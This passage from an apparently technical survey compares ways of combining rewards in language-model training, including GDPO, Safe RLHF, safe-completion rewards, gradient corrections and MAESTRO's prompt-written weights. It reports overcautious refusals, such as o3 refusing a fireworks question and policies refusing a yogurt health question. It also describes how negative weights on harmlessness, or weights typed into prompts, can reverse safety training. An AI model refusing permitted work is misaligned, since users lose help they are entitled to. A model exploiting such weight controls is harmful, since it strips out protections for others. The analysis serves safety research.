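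Controlling the mixture still doesn't produce compromises. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that maximising a policy's lowest average score gives the same optimal value as a weighted sum with the right weights. In the first example, that optimum is the coin toss between complying and refusing. To get compromises, the trainer has to take the lowest score for each response and then average those. The resulting policy averages only 0.40 on each dimension, against 0.48 for the policy trained on the equal-weight sum, but nearly every user gets the balanced answer.

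*Distributional Pareto-Optimal Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares whole distributions of outcomes instead of averages, using autonomous driving as an example. The convexity theorem also assumes that the model can produce any probability distribution over responses, but a language model's shared parameters may prevent this.

### Normalising each reward separately

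GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the total reward, which can discard information that a weighted sum would otherwise keep. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a method published in January 2026 by the chip company NVIDIA, change the order of the calculation. For each prompt they first normalise every reward on its own:

A_k = (r_k − mean of r_k) / (standard deviation of r_k).

The method then adds the results, with weights if needed, as A = w1 A1 + ... + wn An. Finally, it subtracts the mean of A over the whole batch and divides by the standard deviation, which stops the updates from growing as the number of rewards increases.

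Suppose a prompt has two responses, each scored 0 or 1 on two rewards. The table omits the final batch step and uses the paper's form of the standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of responses.

| Total rewards of the two responses | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.7071, 0.7071 | −0.7071, 0.7071 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.7071, 0.7071 | −1.4142, 1.4142 |
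| 1 and 2 | −0.7071, 0.7071 | −0.7071, 0.7071 |
| 1 and 1, each earning a different reward | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

GRPO makes the same update whether the better response scores higher on one reward or on both, while GDPO makes an update twice as large when the response scores higher on both.

GDPO makes no difference in the last row, where the two rewards conflict. The normalised rewards also cancel for three responses that score (1, 1, 0) on the first reward and (0, 0, 1) on the second, because the second reward is exactly 1 minus the first. Liu and colleagues expect GDPO to give non-zero advantages in this example. Two equally weighted rewards cancel in this way whenever every response has the same total. *BalCapRL* (2026), which trains models to caption images, proves that equal totals don't generally lead to equal advantages when rewards are normalised separately. That result holds when the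 weights are unequal or when there are more than two rewards with different spreads.

GDPO helps more when a conflict is nearly balanced. Suppose two responses score (1, 0) and (0, 1.01) on two rewards. GRPO turns the difference of 0.01 in their totals into advantages of −0.7071 and 0.7071, while GDPO gives both 0. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes more generally how negative covariance between rewards shrinks GRPO's shared denominator and so amplifies noise.

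Separate normalisation also removes differences of scale. The helpfulness and harmlessness scores for the four toothache answers have similar spreads, so the two methods favour the answers in almost the same proportions. If the harmlessness scores were ten times as large, GRPO would rank the referral above the combined answer, while GDPO's advantages wouldn't change.

### The GDPO experiments

Liu and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters to call software tools. One reward, from −3 to 3, measured whether the calls were correct, and another, 0 or 1, measured whether the output had the required format. Over five runs, the smaller model averaged 32.81% accuracy with GDPO, compared with 30.18% with GRPO, and formatted 80.66% of its outputs correctly, compared with 76.33%. The larger model also did better with GDPO, by 1.67 percentage points on accuracy and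 0.59 on format. GRPO without its division by the standard deviation would also distinguish reward totals of 1 and 2, but a model trained that way scored 0% on format.

In mathematics, one reward was for a correct final answer and the other was for a response of no more than 4,000 tokens. The largest differences were on AIME, a competition for strong secondary-school students.

| Model | Training | AIME accuracy | Responses over 4,000 tokens |
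|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | None | 29.8% | 91.5% |
| | GRPO | 23.1% | 10.8% |
| | GDPO | 29.4% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| | GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| | GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | None | 63.7% | 71.3% |
| | GRPO | 54.6% | 2.5% |
| | GDPO | 56.9% | 0.1% |

Training with GDPO reduced accuracy less than training with GRPO, but all three models were still less accurate than before training. Across the three models and five mathematics benchmarks, the GDPO-trained models exceeded the length limit less often in all 15 comparisons. They were more accurate in ten, less accurate in four and equally accurate in one, so the paper's statement that GDPO consistently outperforms GRPO holds for length but not for accuracy. AIME-24 has only 30 problems, so a three-point gap there is about one problem.

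The programming experiments used the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. With rewards for passing tests and for length, GDPO's pass rates were 1.1 to 3.3 points higher than GRPO's on four benchmarks, and response lengths were similar. With a third reward, for code that runs without errors, pass rates were about equal, but GDPO's programs had fewer errors and its responses broke the length limit less often on all four benchmarks.

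*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) objects that GDPO still weights rewards implicitly and that gradients can still interfere with each other. The last row of the advantage table supports that objection. GDPO gives a more accurate version of a weighted sum but still makes the same trade-off.

### When an easy reward dominates

In the mathematics runs, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps under both methods, while accuracy fell. Liu and colleagues tried to protect accuracy by lowering the weight on length while keeping the weight on correctness at 1. The share of AIME responses over the limit moved by no more than 1.3 points at length weights of 0.75 and 0.5, and clearly increased only at 0.25.

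They attribute this to the difference in difficulty between the two rewards, since a model can shorten its answer to any problem but can earn the correctness reward only on problems it can solve. GDPO's normalisation probably adds to the effect. If one response out of 16 is too long, its length advantage is −3.75, whereas if eight of the 16 are wrong, each wrong answer has a correctness advantage of only −0.97. Even with a weight of 0.25 on length, the long response's penalty is 0.94, about the same as for a wrong answer.

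Conditioning the easy reward on the hard one works better than lowering the easy reward's weight. The conditioned length reward is 1 if the response is both short and correct, and 0 otherwise.

| Response | Plain total | Conditioned total |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong and short | 1 | 0 |
| Correct and long | 1 | 1 |
| Correct and short | 2 | 2 |

When the rewards for correctness and brevity are simply added, a short wrong answer scores as much as a long correct one. Making the brevity reward conditional on correctness removes the reward for the short wrong answer and leaves the other scores unchanged, so any correct answer now scores higher than any wrong one. Brevity then affects only the ranking among correct answers.

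For the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, conditioning raised GDPO's AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the untrained model's 55.4%, but it also raised the share of responses over the length limit from 0.2% to 12.3%. With GRPO, conditioning raised accuracy only to 53.3%, and 29.2% of responses were too long. Conditioning also made the effect of changing the length weight more predictable, with the share of long responses rising steadily as the weight was lowered.

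### A limit in place of a weight

A developer may instead want the most helpful model that keeps harm below a limit. *Safe RLHF* (2023) brought this idea from constrained reinforcement learning into RLHF.

The method starts with crowdworkers labelling helpfulness and harmlessness separately. They checked each response against 14 categories of harm, marked it safe or unsafe, and then ranked pairs of responses twice, once for each quality. They agreed with one another on 69.00% of helpfulness judgements and 66.53% of safety judgements, compared with 61.65% when they gave a single overall preference.

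The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model R. The harmlessness labels train a cost model C, which gives higher scores to more harmful responses. If y_w is the more harmful response in a pair, and s is +1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one, the loss is

−log σ(C(y_w) − C(y_l)) − log σ(s_w C(y_w)) − log σ(s_l C(y_l)).

The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The other two push the cost scores of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it, which gives the score a fixed zero point that comparisons alone can't provide.

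The researchers wanted every response to have a cost of at most zero. Because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that for all possible responses, they limited the average instead:

maximise J_R = average of R, subject to J_C = average of C + d ≤ 0.

A larger d makes the limit stricter. To solve this, they introduce a Lagrange multiplier λ, which acts as a price on harm. The policy is trained to maximise J_R − λJ_C while λ adjusts to the current level of harm. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a version for models that also handle images, gives the update as

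ln λ_new = ln λ + α λ J_C,

where α is a learning rate. If λ = 1, α = 0.1 and J_C = 0.5, λ rises to about 1.05. Once the policy is within the limit, J_C is negative and λ falls.

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) divides the combined loss by 1 + λ, which makes explicit that the policy is optimising a weighted sum at every step. At λ = 1 helpfulness and harmlessness have equal weight, and at λ = 3 harmlessness has 75% of the weight. The developer sets the limit on harm rather than the weight, which the algorithm finds. Lu and Jiang's method, COVER, also raises weights during training, but in response to a covariance rather than the level of harm.

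### What the limit achieved

The researchers applied Safe RLHF three times to Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. Crowdworkers labelled 53.08% of the original model's responses to the test prompts as harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. Human judges also rated the final model 364 points higher for helpfulness on the Elo scale, which is used to rank chess players. The test prompts were partly designed to provoke harm, and new attack prompts collected between rounds contributed to the improvement.

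For the first round, the researchers also trained with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved one quality but worsened the other, and weights of 1 and 2 still did worse than the adjustable multiplier. However, with a KL penalty and a policy free to take any form, the best policy under the limit is also the best policy for some fixed weight λ. A finer search might have found that weight, so the multiplier's main advantage may be that it finds the weight in a single run.

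A limit on a policy's average score also allows extreme responses. Suppose average harmlessness must be at least 0.4 in the example with three responses. The best policy complies 60% of the time and refuses 40% of the time, for an average helpfulness of 0.6. If every response had to score at least 0.4 on harmlessness, the best policy would always compromise, for an average helpfulness of 0.4.

A later test shows that a low average cost can hide many harmful responses. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, trained Mistral-7B with Safe RLHF. The average cost was −1.83, but only 68.35% of the responses counted as harmless. The average cost was already −1.78 before this training, so if the limit was zero, the model already met it and the constraint would not have pushed it to reduce harm further. Helpfulness rose from 2.33 to 5.02.

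The method can also make a model too cautious. Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, tested it on three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Of the five methods they compared, it had the lowest helpfulness score on Mistral-7B but the third highest on Llama-3.1-8B. The same limit can evidently lead to quite different policies, depending on the starting model and the training details.

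Some later methods change the limit. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), HC-RLHF requires high statistical confidence that a policy is safe, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) keeps the limit but replaces the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty.

### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

OpenAI multiplied the reward signals together when it trained GPT-5. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain that the company's earlier models learned either to comply or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to intend. This made them sensitive to wording. For example, o3 gave full details in response to a neutrally phrased technical question about igniting fireworks material, but refused a slightly more suspicious request for the same information.

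Safe-completion training scores the response instead. For each safety-related prompt, one grader gives a safety score s from 0 to 1, with 0 for severe or definite violations of the written policy and intermediate values for minor or borderline ones. Another gives a helpfulness score h from 0 to 1. The reward is

r = h × s.

A response that is useless or seriously unsafe gets no reward, however well it does on the other objective. A response can help directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal and suggesting a safe alternative. A refusal that offers a useful alternative can therefore get a high reward, but a bare refusal can't.

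The paper describes the aim as maximising helpfulness while strictly following the safety policy, but multiplying the helpfulness score h by the safety score s does not give safety strict priority. A response with h = 1 and s = 0.6 earns 0.6, while a perfectly safe response with h = 0.5 earns 0.5. Between the extremes, helpfulness can make up for a minor violation.

Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, whose size OpenAI hasn't disclosed. The versions differed only in their safety training. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, the safe-completion version was safer than the other when the user's intent was unclear and about as safe when it was plainly benign or malicious, though it was slightly less safe on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour. Its safe responses to malicious prompts scored more than a point higher for helpfulness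 on a four-point scale.

Human reviewers compared the two versions on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour.

| Measure | Refusal training | Safe-completion training |
|---|---|---|
| Responses judged safe | 87% | 90% |
| Judged more helpful (ties excluded from both) | 30% | 53% |

The share of responses rated clearly unsafe fell by a third. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the two versions were equally safe, and the safe-completion version's safe responses were about half a point more helpful.

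The human comparison is the better evidence on helpfulness. On the automatic scale, a bare refusal scores 1 and a response that adds safety advice scores 2, so part of the gain on malicious prompts comes from rewarding such advice in training. The scale also covers only safe responses, and the two versions gave safe responses to different sets of prompts. GPT-5's advantage over o3 was larger still, with 90% of its responses judged safe compared with 85% of o3's, but those models differ in much more than safety training.

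The experiment can't show how much multiplying the two scores contributed, because the new training also changed the example responses, the written policy and the definition of helpfulness. Giving credit for constructive refusals removes some of the conflict between the scores before any rule combines them, so a weighted sum of the same scores might have done nearly as well. Training a third version on that sum would have isolated the effect of multiplying.

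### Changing the update instead of the score

Gradient methods keep a separate loss for each objective and combine the directions in which training on each would move the parameters. The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) finds the shortest weighted average of these directions, using non-negative weights. If that average isn't zero, a small enough step along it improves every objective.

MGDA also improves the objectives at equal rates, which can slow progress on an objective that still has much room to improve. Li, Zhang and colleagues' method, GAPO, first rescales the gradients so that objectives with larger gradients improve faster. On Mistral-7B, MGDA scored 7.34 for helpfulness and 5.94 for harmlessness, while one version of GAPO scored 7.48 and 7.92. A policy trained only for helpfulness scored 9.52 for helpfulness and −11.77 for harmlessness.

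Neither method, in its basic form, lets the developer state which objective matters more. RACO, the method in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, starts from a weighted gradient and corrects it. Each objective i, from 1 to m, has a DPO loss with gradient gi and a weight wi, and each step works as follows.

1. Compute the weighted gradient g0 = w1 g1 + ... + wm gm.
2. Find the mixture of gradients, with shares p1, ..., pm, that best protects the objective the step would serve worst.
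3. Reduce any share p_i that is larger than w_i to w_i, which the paper calls clipping.
4. Rescale the clipped mixture to c times the length of g0, where c is between 0 and 1, and add it to g0.

Suppose two losses have gradients (1, 0) and (−0.5, 1), with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The weighted gradient is (0.7, 0.2). A small step of size η against it lowers the first loss by 0.70η but raises the second by 0.15η. With c = 0.4, the correction points along the second gradient and changes the direction to (0.57, 0.46). The step now lowers the first loss by 0.57η and the second by 0.18η.

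Clipping has no effect in that example because the correction uses only one gradient. If the shares were 0.3 and 0.7, clipping would leave the first unchanged and reduce the second to 0.2, so the less important objective would supply 40% of the mixture instead of 70%. The researchers proved that, with two objectives, a clipped step is guaranteed at least as large a reduction in the weighted loss as an unclipped one.

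RACO's main theorem is that any point where training settles is a critical point of the weighted loss, meaning that its gradient is zero, and is also Pareto-critical, meaning that no small step improves every objective. When all the weights are positive, the first property implies the second, because a step that lowered every loss would also lower their weighted sum. Ordinary training on the weighted loss therefore has the same guarantee. The bound on RACO's speed is looser than the bound for ordinary training by a factor of 1/(1 − c²), or about 1.2 at c = 0.4 and 2.8 at c = 0.8. Any advantage must come from the path that training takes, and the evidence for it is experimental.

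The experiments used models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. One task was to summarise Reddit posts, with quality and conciseness as the objectives, which conflicted on 60% of the 92,858 pairs. With unequal weights, two competing methods generally improved the more heavily weighted objective and worsened the other, while RACO improved both. For Llama-3.1-8B with a weight of 0.8 on quality, all three methods improved quality, but only RACO also improved conciseness.

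The results for helpfulness and harmlessness were less clear. GPT-5.1 compared pairs of responses, giving priority to harmlessness. When helpfulness had a weight of 0.8 in training, RACO's win rates against the other methods were 53 to 77%. At equal weights they were 47 to 71%, and at a helpfulness weight of 0.2 some were only 43 to 48%. The researchers attribute the lower rates to RACO giving up a little harmlessness for much more helpfulness. The percentages are all consistent with a test of 83 prompts, with ties counted as half a win. With so few prompts, any rate between about 39 and 61% could be due to chance.

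A correction for opposed gradients can help only where gradients are opposed, and in Lu and Jiang's runs they mostly weren't.

### Matching the rule to the goal

A weighted sum suits qualities that people would trade off at a constant rate, such as polish and brevity in a summary. Normalising each reward first keeps differences in scale from changing that rate. A weighted sum is a poor choice if users need every reply to be balanced, since it can produce a model that favours one quality in some replies and a different one in others.

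A developer setting a minimum standard should first decide whether it applies to each reply or to the overall failure rate. A developer who promises to keep harmful replies below 1% needs to limit the share of harmful replies rather than the average harm score, because very safe replies can offset harmful ones in the average, as in the Mistral-7B test. If every reply must meet the standard, the trainer can give zero reward to any that falls short, though the trained policy may still produce some.

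Conditioned rewards suit strict priorities, such as correctness before brevity, as long as the model sometimes achieves the more important goal. If it solves a problem 5% of the time, 44% of groups of 16 responses contain no correct answer, and in those groups neither reward gives it anything to learn from. Putting the priority into preference labels is less reliable. Liang and colleagues labelled pairs of responses by helpfulness when both were safe, and by harmlessness otherwise. Both a cost model and GPT-4o rated models trained with DPO on these labels well below models trained with Safe RLHF for harmlessness. DPO weights a pair the same whether safety or helpfulness decided its label, which may be why the priority was lost.

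A product is appropriate when neither quality is worth much without the other, and when both scores have a meaningful zero.

The choice of rule matters less when the model can write a good compromise. For the toothache question, the combined answer has the highest weighted sum for any helpfulness weight between 0.19 and 0.89. It also has the highest minimum score. If the rule is to pick the most helpful answer that meets a harmlessness standard, the combined answer is chosen for any standard above −0.5, the dosing answer's harmlessness score, and up to 1.2.

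## Can one model be given a different balance on request?

A developer who combines objectives with a sum, a product or a limit must choose one balance before anybody uses the model. But an adult with toothache may want the full dosing schedule, while a school may want a more cautious assistant. Training a separate policy for every balance soon becomes expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to postpone the choice until the model is in use. They average the parameters of several models, mix the models' predictions, or train one model to follow weights written in its prompt.

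### Averaging the parameters

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, start with one fine-tuned model and make a copy for each reward signal. They train each copy on its own signal alone. When a user's preferred weights are known, they average the copies parameter by parameter:

θ(w) = w1 θ1 + ... + wM θM.

The result is a single model of the usual size, so running it takes no extra compute. The developer can use the requested weights directly as coefficients, or try several mixtures and keep the one that scores best for that user on test prompts.

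Averaging two networks' parameters need not average their behaviour, so it isn't obvious that this should work. Rame and colleagues' working hypothesis is that the averaged model scores at least as high on every dimension as the weighted average of the separate models' scores. This held in their experiments with the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. They also measured how much of the space of possible scores each method left uncovered. On news summaries, averaging two models did slightly worse than training a separate policy for each balance (0.367 against 0.340), but on Reddit summaries it did slightly better (1.176 against 1.186).

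Averaging the weights of two models only works if they share a starting point. Part of a language model multiplies two matrices together, and flipping the sign of both leaves the product unchanged. Two models that differ only in those signs behave identically, but averaging them sets both matrices to zero. Copies of one model that have had only a little further training are unlikely to differ this much.

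### Mixing the predictions

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, keep the single-target models separate and combine their outputs. At each step, every model gives a probability for each possible next token. Multi-objective decoding raises each probability to the power of that model's weight, multiplies the results and picks the token s with the largest product:

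π1(s)^w1 × ... × πM(s)^wM.

Suppose a helpfulness model would begin its answer to the toothache question with "Take" 80% of the time and "Please" 20% of the time, while a harmlessness model would use them 10% and 90% of the time. Each probability is raised to the power of its model's weight, and the results for each word are multiplied. With weights of 0.5 each, the products are 0.28 for "Take" and 0.42 for "Please". With weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on harmlessness, they are 0.43 and 0.31, so the answer begins with "Take".

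The rule comes from the exact solution to KL-penalised training, in which each model's probability for a response y is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(r_i(y)/β). If the weights sum to one, multiplying the models together gives

π_ref(y) exp((w1 r1(y) + ... + wM rM(y))/β),

up to a constant. This is the best policy for the weighted sum, so for whole responses, mixing well-trained models gives the same policy as training on that sum. Choosing one token at a time is only an approximation, since the best opening word depends on what could follow it.

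Averaging parameters has no comparable guarantee. Shi and colleagues proved that the best policy can be one that no average of the models' parameters produces. In their test with three equally weighted objectives and 7-billion-parameter models, mixing predictions gave a 12.8% higher overall reward than averaging parameters. However, mixing predictions requires keeping every model in memory and running each one for every token.

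### Writing the weights in the prompt

One policy can cover every balance if it takes the objectives' weights as input. During training, the trainer draws a set of weights, writes them into the prompt, samples a response and rewards it with the weighted sum of the objectives' rewards. A model without this training can also be given weights in its prompt, but *MATO* (2026) found that the resulting balances were poorly spread out, and *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that the outcome can depend on how the weights are worded.

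He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model in this way and also penalised it when its average rewards strayed too far from the requested weights. They tested control by comparing the order of the requested weights with the order of the resulting balances, using Kendall's tau, which equals 1 when the orders match exactly. Their model scored 1.00 on both humour–helpfulness and harmlessness–helpfulness, but Rewarded Soups did nearly as well, with 1.00 and 0.96 respectively. Tau also doesn't measure the size of a change, so a model whose behaviour barely moved would still score 1.00 if every small movement were in the right order.

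### MAESTRO

The most developed recent example is MAESTRO, the method in *Which Preferences to Train On?* (October 2026). It trains LLaMA-2-7B on prompts that begin with a sentence such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." The prompt then briefly describes each objective, instructs the model to prioritize the one with the higher weight, and ends with the user's request. For this example, the training reward is 0.8 times the harmlessness score plus 0.2 times the helpfulness score.

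The trainer must still decide which weights to practise on. Suppose a change in the policy raises its weighted score by 1 at 90% of the possible weights and lowers it by 1 at the other 10%. The average rises by 0.8, although users in the second group are worse off. MAESTRO therefore trains the policy against an adversary, a procedure that shifts the practice weights towards those on which the policy does worst:

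maximise over θ the minimum over α of the average of w · J(θ, w), with w drawn from Dirichlet(α).

Here J(θ, w) is the policy's average score on each objective when the prompt contains w. The Dirichlet distribution produces random weights that sum to one and has one setting, α_i, for each objective. With two objectives and both settings at 1, every balance is equally likely. Settings of 5 produce mostly even balances, and settings of 0.5 produce mostly lopsided ones. Each round of training has four steps.

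1. Draw eight sets of weights from the current distribution and let the policy answer a prompt with each.
2. Score every answer on each objective relative to the other seven, so that an objective with large raw scores doesn't dominate, and combine the results using that answer's weights to get R_j.
3. Adjust α to make low-scoring weights more likely.
4. Draw 64 new sets of weights and train the policy on the ordinary weighted reward with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

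The adjustment in step 3 is

α_i ← α_i exp(−η g_i),

where g_i is the average of (R_j − R̄)(log w_ij − expected log w_i) over the eight answers. If answers with an unusually large weight on objective i score below average, g_i is negative and α_i grows. The researchers describe the procedure as a heuristic, because relative scores don't give the exact gradient of their objective.

"Worst" here means the lowest weighted score, which may not be where the policy has most to learn. Suppose the policy can only comply, scoring (1, 0) on the two objectives, or refuse, scoring (0, 1). A perfect policy then scores 1 when one objective has all the weight, but only 0.5 when the weights are equal. The adversary would keep choosing equal weights even though the policy could not improve there. Measuring the shortfall from the best achievable score would avoid this, but finding that score would require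 training a separate policy for every set of weights.

### What MAESTRO achieved

The researchers compared methods by hypervolume, the area of the score space where at least one of a method's policies scores as well or better on both objectives. The area is measured from a fixed point of poor scores, so figures can be compared only within a column. Of the competing methods, Bone Soups averages models trained on skewed mixtures of the rewards, Rewards-in-Context puts target scores in the prompt and trains by imitation, and Panacea builds the preference weights into a small set of added parameters. The table gives averages over five seeds, with training time for the harmless–helpful pair.

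| Method | GPU hours | Harmless–helpful | Humour–helpful | Summary–faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 8.95 | 10.59 | 8.87 | 1.48 |
| Bone Soups | at least 18.78 | 9.48 | 6.98 | 1.47 |
| Rewarded Soups | 18.53 | 8.79 | 5.54 | 0.92 |
| Panacea | 20.37 | 7.72 | 4.46 | 0.79 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 20.12 | 6.60 | 4.55 | 1.32 |

MAESTRO clearly did best on the two dialogue pairs, which used the BeaverTails dataset. On summarisation it tied with Bone Soups, since the difference of 0.01 is much smaller than the variation between seeds. At the worst-served weights, MAESTRO's weighted score on harmless–helpful was 0.76, against 0.41 for Bone Soups, but on summarisation Bone Soups was ahead, at −0.18 against −0.28.

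Training a separate policy for each of the eleven balances tested took 101.94 GPU hours, or about 9.3 hours per policy. MAESTRO took 8.95 GPU hours, about as much as one of those policies, and the researchers found that its front matched or exceeded the one from all eleven.

The model also seems to have learned something general about reading weights. When a policy trained on one dialogue pair was given prompts for the other pair, it covered four to five times the range that the starting model covered with the same prompts.

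To test whether MAESTRO needed its adversary, the researchers repeated the training on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data with fixed distributions of balances. Of the three they tried, the one concentrated on even balances, with both settings at 5, was the best for harmless–helpful but the worst for humour–helpful, where it made the front collapse. Settings of 0.5, which favour lopsided balances, recovered the front. A distribution tuned on one pair of objectives could therefore be a bad choice for another, while MAESTRO matched or beat all three on both pairs.

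The reason for the benefit is less clear. The researchers argue that the adversary concentrates on balances between the extremes, because weighted scores are lowest there. That is hard to reconcile with the humour–helpful result, in which training mostly on even balances did the most damage. The benefit may come from changing the distribution of balances during training, but testing this would require a comparison with a schedule that simply moved from one fixed distribution to another.

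### How much is there to trade?

A choice of weights is useful only if there is a trade-off between the objectives. The researchers took responses from the starting model, before training it on either reward, and measured how often two reward models ranked a pair of responses in the same order. Unrelated scores would agree 50% of the time.

| Task | Objectives | Agreement | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
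| Dialogue (HH-RLHF) | Harmless–helpful | 26.0% | −0.65 |
| Dialogue (BeaverTails) | Harmless–helpful | 26.1% | −0.66 |
| Dialogue (BeaverTails) | Humour–helpful | 35.6% | −0.43 |
| Dialogue (HH-RLHF) | Humour–helpful | 38.3% | −0.35 |
| Summarisation | Summary quality–faithfulness | 43.6% | −0.19 |
| Summarisation, other quality model | Summary quality–faithfulness | 43.8% | −0.19 |

On dialogue, the harmlessness and helpfulness models disagreed about nearly three quarters of the pairs, so a user who asks for more of one should usually expect less of the other. On summarisation, the scores were almost unrelated. With the second quality model, MAESTRO gave nearly identical summaries whatever the weights, and even separately trained policies differed only slightly. The researchers conclude that there is little trade-off between these objectives.

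Low conflict can't be the whole explanation. By the covariance law, moving all the weight from the second reward to the first changes the first reward's gain in one small step by

η [Var(r1) − Cov(r1, r2)].

Negative covariance makes this larger, which fits the dialogue results. But even when the covariance is zero, the variance remains, so a request should still have some effect unless the available responses get similar scores, as short summaries of the same post may well do. A developer deciding whether to offer a slider should therefore check how much responses vary on each dimension as well as how often the reward models agree.

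### A requested weight is not a promised level

"Be 80% harmless" sets how much a gain in harmlessness counts against a loss in helpfulness. It doesn't mean that 80% of answers will be harmless, or that any answer will score 80% for harmlessness, because the result depends on the answers available. For the toothache question, the combined answer wins over a wide range of weights. Under a weak KL penalty, moving a helpfulness slider from 20% to 85% would therefore change almost nothing, but moving it a little further could lead the model to give the riskier dosing answer.

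In an example from MAESTRO, a user asks which animals they can hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model lists game animals. With equal weights it adds advice about licences and local laws, and with all the weight on harmlessness it refuses to answer. On HH-RLHF, policies with a high harmlessness weight refused a question about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training gave such refusals high scores, but a different harmlessness model penalised them. Raising a weight makes the policy follow that reward model more closely, including where its scores are wrong.

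Users who ask directly for a level don't reliably get it either. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) asked models to rewrite texts to be, for instance, slightly more formal or much harder to read. They split each error into miscalibration (too much or too little of the requested change) and side effects (changes nobody requested). Suppose a user wants reading difficulty to rise by 0.4 and formality to stay the same, but both rise by 0.3. Miscalibration is the shortfall divided by the requested change, 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. The side-effect score is the unrequested movement divided by the total distance moved, 0.3/0.42 = 0.71.

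The median side-effect score for Llama-3.3-70B was 0.72, about the same as in this example. The model did worse on requests that went against the usual pattern, such as making a text harder to read but less formal. Reinforcement learning on an 8-billion-parameter model cut average miscalibration from 0.99 to 0.29, while the side-effect score rose from 0.147 to 0.160. The untrained model's score of 0.147 makes it look better than it was, because in 13% of cases it avoided side effects by copying out the original text unchanged.

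Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, found similar leakage when controlling a model by adding a direction for each value to its internal activations. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.7, 70% of a push along one also acts along the other. Their correction would add 1.96 units of the first direction and subtract 1.37 of the second, leaving a net push of 1 on the first and 0 on the second. On a 3-billion-parameter model, the correction raised the gap between the intended effect and the average effect on other values from 5.9 to 14.0 percentage points. The intended effect rose by only 1.6 points, so most of the gain came from less leakage.

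Hypervolume can't detect this kind of leakage. *One Policy, Many Styles* (2026), a study of robot control, points out that the usual measures of coverage and utility don't separate the change a user asked for from the changes that came with it.

### Asking for less harmlessness

Training a policy on every balance includes training it with no weight on harmlessness. MAESTRO's paper illustrates its prompt format with a request for bomb-making instructions at "80% harmless", and the format also lets a user enter 0%. Hiding the weight setting from users may not prevent this, because the weights are ordinary text that a user could type into a message. The experiments don't test whether the model would follow weights typed there.

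Mixing the predictions of separate policies can push a model's behaviour beyond what they were trained to do. Shi and colleagues gave harmlessness a negative weight when combining two policies built on the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model. Changing the weights on helpfulness and harmlessness from 1 and 0 to 5 and −4 lowered the harmlessness score from −8.26 to −14.88, while helpfulness hardly changed (7.28 to 7.49). With the second pair of weights, the model recommended a way to burn down a house, although neither policy had been trained to be harmful. Because a negative weight can reverse the effect of harmlessness training, a service that offers this kind of control has to restrict the weights it accepts.

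### Which dimensions should users control?

The strongest reason not to let users adjust a dimension is that their choice may harm other people. Someone who asks for a phishing website gains from a lower harmlessness weight, but the people it defrauds have no say in the setting. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public account of how its models should behave, accordingly separates fixed, root-level rules from defaults that users or developers can override. A user can ask for insulting jokes about themselves, for example, but not for help with a bomb. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the fixed rules mostly forbid conduct that could contribute to catastrophe or direct physical harm, or break the law.

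The model's default tone can adapt to hints in the conversation, but its defaults on truthfulness and objectivity change only on explicit instruction, so that the user knows about the change. The company says its models don't yet fully meet these intentions.

One argument for wider choice is that a fixed balance is also somebody's choice. Rame and colleagues argue that settling trade-offs before training leaves them to engineers and makes them harder to see, while choosing afterwards could serve groups that an average preference neglects. The admissions chatbot that dropped advice on grants for low-income students is the kind of case they mean. OpenAI gives a related reason for limiting its fixed rules, which is that a company that trained models to obey only instructions it thought good for society would be deciding what is moral for everyone. But Rame and colleagues also warn that personalised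 models may reinforce users' biases and polarise public debate, and they favour personalisation within limits.

Setting bounds on whole dimensions is too crude, because a single harmlessness score covers both the risk a person with toothache takes with their own stomach and the risk a phisher imposes on strangers. There is a good case for letting informed adults accept more risk to themselves, but hardly any for letting users increase the risk to others. To allow only the first, a developer needs separate scores for harm to the user and harm to others. The developer could then hold harm to others to a fixed limit throughout training and let the prompt vary only the remaining weights.

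Even that wouldn't protect a fixed dimension completely, because changing an adjustable one can change it too, as changes in warmth affected accuracy in Ibrahim and colleagues' models. A developer who lets users adjust warmth but not accuracy would still have to measure accuracy at every warmth setting.

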